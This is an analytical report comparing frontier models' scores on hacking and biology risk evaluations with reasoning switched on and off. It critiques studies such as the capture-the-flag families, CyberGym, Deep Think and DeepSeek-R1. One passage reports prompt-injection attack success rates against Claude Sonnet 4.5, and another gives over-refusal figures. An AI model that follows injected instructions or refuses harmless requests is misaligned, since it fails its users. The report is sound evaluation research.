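A newer model can do worse than an older one on some tasks. On one of Anthropic's internal sets of AI research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440, while its successors Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.355 and 0.365. Anthropic suggested this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for the older model.

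Changes in the tools could also affect the hacking comparison. Anthropic introduced a terminal tool for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that let the model manage several sessions at once, but doesn't say whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) had the same tool when it was tested. If it didn't, some of the gain may come from the tool rather than the model.

Counting success over 30 attempts also hides most improvements in reliability. Anthropic did notice that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more consistent on binary exploitation challenges that earlier models could already solve. Extended thinking may have contributed, but so may other differences between the model generations.

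Anthropic's notes on the failures give some reason to think that more reasoning could help. Anthropic attributed the failures on web challenges to weak general reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge about web attacks, and found that the model struggled to connect several steps on network challenges. Giving the model more time to think on the same challenges would have tested this, but Anthropic published no such test.

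### Thinking settings for later Claude models

Anthropic continued to use both modes in its safety testing after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No matched scores for thinking on and off have turned up for hacking or biology tests in its cards for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The settings that it does give are these:

| Card | Biology tests | Hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
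| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Thinking on in all | Mode not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Thinking on in most | Mode not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Thinking on in most | Mode not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Thinking on for FigQA | Thinking off for CyberGym, with a "think" tool; mode not stated for CTFs |

The change from "all" to "most" makes the later biology scores harder to use, because Anthropic doesn't identify the exceptions. In the planning trial for the Claude 4 models, participants averaged 63% with Claude Opus 4, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 25% without a model. The trial can't show how much extended thinking helped, because participants could choose when to use it.

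Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges when Anthropic allowed 30 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of a nearly identical set under the same rule. Anthropic attributed the newer model's progress in cybersecurity to better general coding and "agentic reasoning", plus training in particular skills such as finding and patching vulnerabilities, but did not estimate how much each contributed. "Agentic reasoning" here seems to mean skill at working through a long task, which a model can have with extended thinking on or off.

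Anthropic described its settings more fully for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, the model must reproduce a known vulnerability from a general description of it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 65.2% of the tasks with one attempt at each. Extended thinking was off, but the model had a "think" tool for writing notes between actions. The result shows that the model could do well without extended thinking, but not how well it would do without written reasoning.

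Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved an average of 90% of the Cybench challenges per attempt, and solved all of them at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic doesn't say which thinking mode it used for these runs, but the other mode couldn't have scored higher on the 30-attempt measure.

Anthropic used the CyberGym settings more widely for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to trusted cyber defenders in April 2026. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of the model's system card, all the cyber benchmarks ran with thinking off and the "think" tool available. With these settings, Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in the test on every attempt. The usual practice is to keep thinking on to get the best possible score. Anthropic may have turned it off because it found that notes between actions worked about as well for long hacking tasks, or for cost or convenience.

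The biology results usually lack a thinking-off score, while some of the more recent hacking results lack a thinking-on score. Combining them wouldn't fill these gaps, because they come from different tests.

Anthropic has published results with thinking on and off for some tests of safe behaviour. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its predecessors against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task. These tests measure how well a model resists an attack, so they provide little evidence of how well it could carry one out. But they show that turning thinking on can raise the same model's resistance in some settings and lower it in others.

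| Single attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, no added safeguards | Attack success, thinking off | Attack success, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 31.6% | 18.3% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 19.0% | 41.8% |

Thinking made the model more resistant to attacks in the coding tasks, but when the model operated a computer, attacks succeeded more than twice as often with thinking on. In computer use, attacks on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 14.4% of the time with thinking off and 12.0% with it on, so thinking was no longer a disadvantage. If the effect of thinking on hacking skill varies as much between models, results for one Claude model might not predict results for the next.

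Anthropic's first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, suggested that thinking made unnecessary refusals somewhat more common. In Anthropic's May 2025 tests, however, the model refused 0.64% of harmless requests with thinking off and 0.26% with it on. The February prompts included many that were harmful or borderline, which may explain the difference. The later figures give little reason to think that extra refusals lowered the model's score on ordinary biology questions with thinking on.

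It is less clear whether Anthropic has published matched results with thinking on and off for its newest models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in its system card, but comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores would reflect the safeguards or the test settings rather than a difference in reasoning ability.

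## Does switching reasoning on help AI agents solve hacking challenges?

Outside researchers have compared models' hacking performance with reasoning on and off, which Anthropic's system cards don't do, and their results differ widely. Switching reasoning on barely changed how most models did on simple capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, but it nearly tripled GPT-5's success rate on flaws in real software. This is partly because the main CTF study left little room for reasoning to help. That study also seems to include fewer true comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off than its headline finding suggests.

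### Sixteen challenges in 24 versions each

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models understand a hacking challenge or only recognise it from their training data. The researchers, from Imperial College London and AISI, built a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the code does, so the same attack works on every version.

The tool can insert useless loops, conditions, functions or comments, or a mixture of all four. It can also rename everything in the original code, and it can run the result through an obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to read by encrypting its text and compressing the file. Six insertion options (including "none"), each with or without renaming and obfuscation, give 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original. The researchers call this set a family.

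The team made families from 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from Intercode, another public collection. Some challenges involve undoing simple encryption or changing a supplied program, and a few only require running one. The team tested nine models in 13 configurations and ran each configuration five times on every version, for a total of 24,960 runs. The agents could run shell commands and Python scripts. Each run allowed three attempts to submit the flag and up to 200,000 tokens.

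Four of the models appear twice, at a default setting and with reasoning set to high. The team also ran DeepSeek V3.2 with high reasoning but threw out the results because of a bug in how the model called tools. The team tested Claude Opus 4.5 only at its default setting, partly to save money and partly because Anthropic controls thinking with a token budget and had no official "high" level.

| Model | Default score (90% interval) | High-reasoning score (90% interval) | Change |
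|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% (44.5–48.3) | 52.4% (50.7–54.0) | +6.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.4% (46.8–50.1) | 48.8% (47.3–50.4) | +0.4 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% (47.2–50.5) | 47.6% (45.9–49.3) | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% (58.5–62.2) | 56.1% (54.4–57.8) | −4.3 |

Honarvar and colleagues concluded that explicit reasoning has little effect on whether a model solves these challenges.

### Ranking scores are not solve rates

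The percentages in the table compare the configurations with one another. For each version of each challenge, the researchers averaged a configuration's five runs and compared the result with that of each of the other 12 configurations. A better result earned 1 point, a tie half a point and a worse result nothing. The final score is the average over all 384 versions. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning scored 52.4%, so it would beat a randomly chosen other configuration slightly more than half the time, counting ties as half-wins. The percentage of challenges it solved could be much higher or lower than 52.4%.

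A ranking score can exaggerate or hide an improvement. If every rival solves a version in four of its five runs, a model that improves from four successes to five rises from 50% to 100% on that version. If every rival succeeds in all five runs, a model that improves from no successes to four stays at 0%. GPT-5.1's 6-point rise therefore can't be converted into a number of extra challenges solved.

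The rise seems to come from more than one family of challenges. The researchers single out one family on which reasoning helped GPT-5.1 substantially, where the model has to run a script and convert the number it prints into another format. That family is one of 16, so it can move the overall score by at most 6.25 points, and only if GPT-5.1 goes from losing to every rival on all 24 versions to beating every rival on all of them. Ties must be common on challenges this easy, so some of the 6 points almost certainly came from other families.

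### Only one pair is clearly on against off

The study calls the lower setting "default minimal reasoning" in one place and "no reasoning" in another, and it doesn't list what "default" meant for each model. The developers' documentation suggests that the default differed considerably from model to model.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.1 uses a reasoning setting called "none" unless the developer chooses a higher one, so thinking is fully off by default. The GPT-5.1 runs therefore seem to compare the same model weights with thinking off and on. They are the only pair with a clear gain from turning thinking on.

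Gemini 3 Pro is nearly the opposite case, because it uses high thinking when the developer sets no level, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. If the researchers left the level unset, they tested the same configuration twice, and reasoning didn't cause the 4.3-point drop. Some of GPT-5.1's gain could then be noise too, since two identical configurations would have scored 4.3 points apart with intervals that don't overlap. The researchers may instead have set a lower level, but the guide lists no "off" setting, so they would have compared less thinking with more.

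The Kimi pair is doubtful for another reason. The study lists the July 2025 Kimi K2 model, which The Decoder reported had no special reasoning training. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning version in November 2025. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, quotes the company as saying it built that version from Kimi K2, and Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking*, a guide for developers, lists it as a model whose thinking can't be turned off. Either both sets of runs used the July model, which had no reasoning mode for the "high" setting to switch on, or the high-reasoning runs used the November model, which has the same base but different weights. The 0.4-point difference fits the first possibility slightly better but doesn't settle the question.

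Qwen 3 Max is the hardest to classify because the study gives its release date as September 2025 but doesn't name the version. At the end of 2025, Alibaba Cloud listed switchable thinking only for a preview version, where it was off by default. The company later offered thinking in a version dated January 2026. If both runs used the preview, the weights were the same with thinking on and off, but if they used the ordinary September version, the thinking setting may have had no effect.

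The general finding that reasoning has little impact rests on four pairs. Only one of them clearly tests the question, and its result was better with reasoning on.

### How the test could hide a benefit

The researchers chose challenges that models could already solve. This suited their main question, since they would have learned nothing from making an impossible challenge harder to read. But it removed most of the challenges that models might have solved only with reasoning. In a trial with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, two of the 18 suitable Cybench challenges and 19 of the 20 from Intercode qualified. The trial models almost never solved the rest within the token limit. The team then dropped five of the Intercode challenges for technical reasons.

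Solve rates for all 13 configurations together show how the difficulty fell out:

| Versions of each challenge | Number | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 98.0% |
| Renamed, or with one kind of added code, or both | 9 | 81.2–97.3% |
| With all four kinds of added code | 2 | 55.7–64.0% |
| Obfuscated | 12 | 22.9–28.8% |

On the ten easiest versions, the models succeeded 93% of the time on average, so reasoning could not add much. The obfuscated versions are harder than their overall success rates suggest, because three of the 16 challenges need little more than running the supplied program, which works just as well when the code is unreadable. Nearly every configuration solved those three in every version. If they account for 3/16 of the attempts (about 19%), the success rate on the other 13 challenges was only about 5–12% after obfuscation.

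Only two of the 24 versions therefore had solve rates near the middle, where a change in ability is easiest to detect. Averaging over all 24 dilutes any change in those two. If reasoning raised the solve rate by 12 percentage points on both and had no effect on the other 22, the overall rate would rise by just 1 point.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents outside cybersecurity, has a clear example of the same problem. It reports tests of Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two programming tasks. The scores were identical at every level, although the cost of one task rose from $1.00 to $4.79. The researchers had checked that the setting was reaching the model, but they declined to conclude that effort doesn't matter because the model already had full marks at its default setting.

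On the obfuscated CTFs, by contrast, a model that failed 90% of the time had plenty of room to improve, so a large benefit from reasoning might have shown up. But the token limit weakens this evidence. Of all failed runs in the CTF study, 97.9% ended because the agent used up its 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues took this to mean that the rewritten code made the models work harder but did not usually lead them to wrong conclusions.

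The study describes the token limit as a total for the run, so written reasoning presumably counts towards it. Reasoning could therefore improve a model's decisions but cancel out that benefit by using up the tokens sooner. One failed run by DeepSeek V3.2 shows how tight the limit could be. A small mistake in a decompression script sent the model on a long detour, and it seemed to be back on course when its tokens ran out.

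The trade-off also appeared in *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test in which agents train other language models. GPT-5.1 Codex-Max did better at medium effort than at high. High effort used almost twice as many tokens, so the model had to condense its record of earlier work more often to make room, which the researchers think lowered its scores. The later GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort even though it used 2.8 times as many tokens. Under a fixed token limit, more reasoning could therefore lower one model's scores without lowering its successor's.

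The prompt also reduced the difference between the settings. The sample instructions in the CTF study tell the model to "do some reasoning before your actions" and to explain how each command fits into its plan, so agents at the default setting also wrote out reasoning, but in the visible text. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote Python programs made up mostly of comments in which it worked through the problem. The only output of one program was a line stating that it was analysing the encryption.

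### GPT-5 and flaws in real software

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect on a harder test. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, built the test from real vulnerabilities, and Anthropic later used it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To reproduce a vulnerability, the agent searches the project's source code and writes an input meant to trigger the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. In half of the tasks, the project has more than about 387,000 lines of code, so finding the right place is a substantial part of the work.

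The comparison of thinking modes used 300 randomly chosen tasks, with up to 100 steps each. GPT-5 succeeded on 23 tasks (7.7%) at its minimal setting and 66 (22.0%) at high. The reported gains were only modest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each of the four models had the same weights in both modes, although GPT-5's minimal setting may still allow a little reasoning.

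The amount of extra reasoning differed between models. The two Claude models had a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens. The Qwen model could write at most 4,096 tokens at a time, including its reasoning. GPT-5 ran at its high effort setting, and the paper gives no thinking budget for it. The modest gains may show how much a small amount of thinking helps on these tasks, but they are little evidence of how much a larger budget would have helped.

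GPT-5 also scored low at minimal effort. It solved 117 of the full set's 1,507 tasks (7.8%), while GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, solved 141 (9.4%). Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% with thinking off. Part of GPT-5's 14-point gain from more reasoning may therefore make up for a weak minimal mode, as in the invented case where reasoning training made direct answers worse. But part of the gain must be a real advance, because GPT-5's higher score of 22.0% is well above GPT-4.1's.

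Anthropic never published a hacking comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and this is the closest thing to it. Claude models at the time did no extended thinking after the result of a tool call. As a useful precaution, the researchers switched off the models' built-in tool feature for the comparison, presumably so that results would arrive as ordinary messages and the models could think after each one. However, the OpenHands harness includes a "think" tool for notes, which may have helped the agents when thinking was off.

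Comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model would have led to a very different conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons, solved only about 2.5% of the tasks at medium effort. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which has nothing to do with how well it reasons about code.

### Two tests from autumn 2026

More recent comparisons are smaller, and their results are mixed. *CT0* compared thinking on and off for Alias Robotics' own largest model, alias3-max, and for Mistral Large 4, on 171 subtasks that make up 40 Cybench challenges. Each model had one attempt at each subtask. Alias3-max solved 97 subtasks with thinking on and 96 with it off, while Mistral Large 4 solved 93 in both settings.

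The count of fully solved challenges is a little more favourable to thinking, rising from 13 to 17 for alias3-max and staying at 14 for Mistral Large 4. Since alias3-max gained only one subtask overall, failures in other challenges must have offset its extra successes. The models attempted each subtask only once, so the increase could easily be luck.

*SWE-Test* (2026) compares levels of reasoning effort, and no run is marked as having reasoning "off". The model looks for vulnerabilities by predicting an input that will expose them. The researchers ran GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at low, medium and high effort, with 60 trials at each level. With feedback as it worked, the agent passed 15 trials at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without feedback, it passed 4, 2 and 11 respectively.

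High effort added 8 passes with feedback and 7 without, but the proportional gain was much larger without feedback, where the number of passes nearly tripled. This would make sense if an agent that can't test its guesses has to work more out in advance. The researchers advise caution because the numbers are small and medium effort did slightly worse than low in the runs without feedback.

| Test | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
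|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 7.7% (minimal) | 22.0% (high) |
| *CT0*, 171 subtasks | alias3-max | 56.1% (off) | 56.7% (on) |
| *CT0*, 171 subtasks | Mistral Large 4 | 54.4% (off) | 54.4% (on) |
| *SWE-Test*, with feedback | GLM-5.1 | 25.0% (low) | 38.3% (high) |
| *SWE-Test*, without feedback | GLM-5.1 | 6.7% (low) | 18.3% (high) |

### Why the results disagree

Difficulty explains some of the pattern. The large gains come from tests where the model must find or trigger a software flaw and usually fails at the lower setting. The CTF families are mostly short programs that the models solved almost every time or, when the programs were obfuscated, almost never.

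But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Both models in the *CT0* comparison solved a little over half of the subtasks, so they had room to improve, but thinking added almost nothing. This may be because dividing a challenge into subtasks already does some of the planning for the model, or because the limit of five steps per subtask stopped agents from carrying out a better plan. On CyberGym, the two Claude models gained far less than GPT-5 on the same tasks, which suggests that how much a model thinks and how well it performs with thinking off matter at least as much as difficulty.

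The quality of the "off" mode varies between models. OpenAI says that GPT-5.1 with no reasoning is better than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning at coding, following instructions and calling several tools at once. A better "off" mode in GPT-5.1 may partly explain why GPT-5 gained a lot from reasoning on CyberGym while GPT-5.1 gained less on the CTF families. Neither study tested both models, so the effect of the task can't be separated from the effect of the model.

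The CyberGym comparison is also getting old. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.2% on the full set with extended thinking off and a note-taking tool available, about three times GPT-5's best score with thinking on. Repeating the comparison on the newest OpenAI models would be difficult because OpenAI no longer lets users turn reasoning off on some of them. GPT-6 Astra rejects requests that set reasoning to "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol supports neither "none" nor "minimal". Without special access, outside testers can only compare lower and higher reasoning settings on these models.

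## What do the Gemini and DeepSeek comparisons show?

In its safety reports for Gemini 2.5, 3 and 3.1, Google compares ordinary thinking with a heavier form called Deep Think, but never compares the same model with and without thinking. On hacking challenges, Deep Think added little or nothing. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 look like a more useful pair, because DeepSeek has described in detail how it made them, but the US government's tests of DeepSeek's models did not include the original V3.

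### What separates Deep Think from Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasons before it answers. Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, adds parallel thinking, in which the model develops several hypotheses at once. Google DeepMind introduced Deep Think on its Gemini 2.5 Pro web page as an enhanced reasoning mode for that model, which would mean that the two use the same weights.

However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) also describes extra training. Google used new reinforcement learning techniques on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave the model a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems. The two models' weights therefore probably differ, and any gap between the models combines the effects of more reasoning and more training.

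Together, these changes greatly improved scores in mathematics and programming. Deep Think scored 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it scored 87.6%, compared with 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If hacking depended on the same skills, Deep Think's hacking scores should have risen substantially too.

### Deep Think on hacking challenges

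Google gave both models two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The first, the autonomous offence suite, takes its easy challenges from InterCode, its medium ones from Google's own collection and its hard ones from Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals. The second, the key skills benchmark, has 48 challenges from an outside vendor. They test reconnaissance, building and using tools, and staying hidden. In both sets, Google defines "easy" as the level of a college student and "hard" as that of an experienced professional. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

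| Challenges solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Offence suite, easy | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Offence suite, medium | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Offence suite, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills, easy | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Key skills, medium | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Key skills, hard | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Deep Think solved 89 of the 102 challenges in the first set and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86. Both solved 27 of the 48 in the second set.

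The second comparison is unfair to Deep Think because Google made a few of the key skills challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, between the two tests. Older models did worse on the revised set. Google says Deep Think did better than the Gemini 2.5 Pro models on the revised challenges, so the drop from six hard challenges to four probably comes from the revision. Google shows the size of Deep Think's improvement only in a chart.

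The two models may also have had different numbers of attempts, which matters because a challenge counts as solved in both sets of results if any attempt succeeds. On the offence suite, Deep Think had 10 attempts at each easy or hard challenge and 20 at each medium one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google gives only a range of 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. If Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one hard challenge with 30 attempts at each, Deep Think solving three with 10 attempts at each is a larger improvement than the counts suggest. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had only five attempts at each, Deep Think's extra attempts could explain the difference.

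Later figures suggest that giving the ordinary model more attempts may have helped about as much as Deep Think's extra reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard key skills challenges. By then, Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 attempts at each challenge, twice as many as Deep Think had at the hard ones. A model that solves a challenge in 1% of its attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

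The scoring rule may also hide part of what parallel thinking adds. A model that makes 50 attempts at a challenge can already try many ideas, and only one has to work. Deep Think considers several ideas within each attempt, so its advantage should be clearest in the success rate per attempt, which Google didn't publish.

Google judged that Deep Think did better than earlier models on the offence suite, but not substantially better. Outside testers' interim results showed cyber capabilities similar to those of previous models. Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think, with a slightly different thinking prompt from the released version, but didn't think this affected its assessment.

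### Deep Think on biology tests

The biology results favour Deep Think more consistently. It scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every test Google used: an early, single-answer version of SecureBio's virology questions, three LAB-Bench tests (ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios), and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Google ran each test 100 times with the answer options in a different order and averaged the results.

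Anthropic, by contrast, found that longer thinking improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only on ProtocolQA. Deep Think's extra training may explain the difference, since Anthropic changed only the length of the thinking. The size of Deep Think's gains is unclear because Google published the scores only as a chart. Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier gains on these tests as statistically significant but didn't say the same of Deep Think's.

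Deep Think was also the first Gemini model to reach Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google sets these thresholds well below its "critical capability levels", where a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro had stayed below this alert threshold, but that difference does not by itself show that the extra reasoning caused Deep Think to reach it.

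The evidence for that is weak. Google relied mainly on Deep Think's general capabilities and on an exercise in which 15 experts, eight of them internal, tried to get the model's help with specific attack scenarios. The experts estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model than with web searches. They did not compare it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google describes the exercise as an addition to its usual tests, so Deep Think may have crossed the threshold partly because Google tested it more thoroughly.

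Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical capability level itself. It also revised its framework to put more weight on real-world harm. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, even though it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain on CloningScenarios. Its score on the virology questions was not significantly different.

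### One Gemini model with and without Deep Think

In the next generation, Deep Think became more like a mode that can be turned on or off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as an optional setting that applies at inference, when the model produces its answer. This suggests that the weights are the same in both modes.

Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro gives one set of hacking results rather than comparing thinking settings, and it doesn't state the thinking level or whether Deep Think was on. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts that Google judged to make little difference. It solved none of the 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack.

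The rise from 6 to 11 can't be credited to better reasoning alone. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro a tool for reading long files, a web search tool and more steps per attempt than earlier models had. Google warned that these changes rule out a strict comparison between generations.

The harness would also have weakened any comparison of thinking modes, because it included instructions for the model to sum up what it had just observed and check its strategy before each tool call.

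Google did not test one model both ways until February 2026, when it ran extra hacking tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), it ran them because earlier models had already reached the alert threshold for cyber risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but Deep Think did not improve it further, even with a large amount of computation. When Google accounted for the cost of that computation, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it.

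Cost can produce such a result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attempt with Deep Think costs as much as ten ordinary attempts, and that the ordinary mode succeeds 10% of the time. Ten ordinary attempts would then have about a 65% chance of recovering the flag at least once, and Deep Think would need a 65% success rate on a single attempt to match that. Google hasn't published the real figures. Without scores, readers can't tell whether "no higher capability" means identical results or a gap too small for Google to take seriously.

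Even so, this is better evidence than the Gemini 2.5 comparison, because it seems to involve one model and no extra training. It tests whether more reasoning helps a model that already reasons, so it can't show what Gemini 3.1 Pro would lose with no reasoning. Honarvar and colleagues also found no benefit from a higher thinking setting for Gemini 3 Pro, but both of their runs may have used the same setting.

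Google published no such comparison for biology. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and found that the model remained below the alert threshold.

The smaller Flash models would be better suited to an on-off test, since developers can set Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget to zero. Google gave this model up to 200 attempts at each key skills challenge but doesn't state the thinking budget it used. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version for security work, was significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash at finding serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and Safari. Because this compares different models, it doesn't show the effect of turning thinking on or off.

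### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, a pretrained network with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. To make V3, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on example answers and then applied reinforcement learning. To make R1, it started again from V3-Base and trained it differently (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The gap between V3 and R1 therefore also depends on what V3 gained from its own later training.

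DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone. At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, where simple rules or test programs could check the answers. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is:

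A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from the question. Two other terms in the method keep each update small and stop the model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

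DeepSeek didn't reward long reasoning as such, but R1-Zero's reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was often hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style (Dev1).
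2. Reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for reasoning in one language (Dev2).
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning and other material, including code engineering data and examples from V3's own training (Dev3).
4. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness (the final R1).

DeepSeek published scores for each stage of training. Every version reasons before it answers, so the differences in score come from training, not from switching reasoning on.

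| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

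The last two stages barely changed the science score but more than doubled the code-editing score. DeepSeek attributes part of that gain, the rise from 25.6% to 44.8%, to the non-reasoning and code engineering data it added in the third stage. A hacking agent also has to write and change code, so that data could explain part of any lead R1 had over V3 on hacking challenges.

However, R1-Zero scored higher than any later version on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, physics and chemistry. If scores on laboratory questions follow the same pattern, the gap between V3 and R1 would slightly understate how much reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can improve them.

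DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety reward based on 106,000 prompts whose answers it had labelled safe or unsafe. This could make R1 refuse questions about viruses more often or less often than V3, regardless of how well either model could answer them.

The two models' training also overlaps. Epoch AI pointed out that V3 was trained partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1, and that R1 was trained on some of V3's fine-tuning examples. Even V3-Base was trained on a good deal of written reasoning, because its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't include them on purpose.

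Comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero would better isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the two differ only in reinforcement learning. But V3-Base has had no training as an assistant, and R1-Zero follows instructions poorly, so neither would make a good hacking agent.

R1 had its own weaknesses as an agent. DeepSeek wrote that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it was worse than existing models at producing structured output. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, because they take a long time to check, and R1 was not much better than V3 at them. In a harness that requires a correctly formatted command at every turn, R1 could fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of its reasoning.

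### DeepSeek models on hacking and science tests

In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's R1, a May update called R1-0528, and V3.1, a hybrid model from August. CAISI didn't test the original V3, so its results can't be used to compare V3 with R1.

Two Chinese projects cover both hacking and biology and are more likely to include a comparison of models with thinking on and off. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 difficult scenarios to its test of autonomous cyberattacks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek.

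CAISI published the three models' scores in December 2025 with its results for Kimi K2 Thinking. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit publicly known software flaws.

| Test | R1 (thinking on) | R1-0528 (thinking on) | V3.1 (mode not stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Cybench | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| GPQA | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% |

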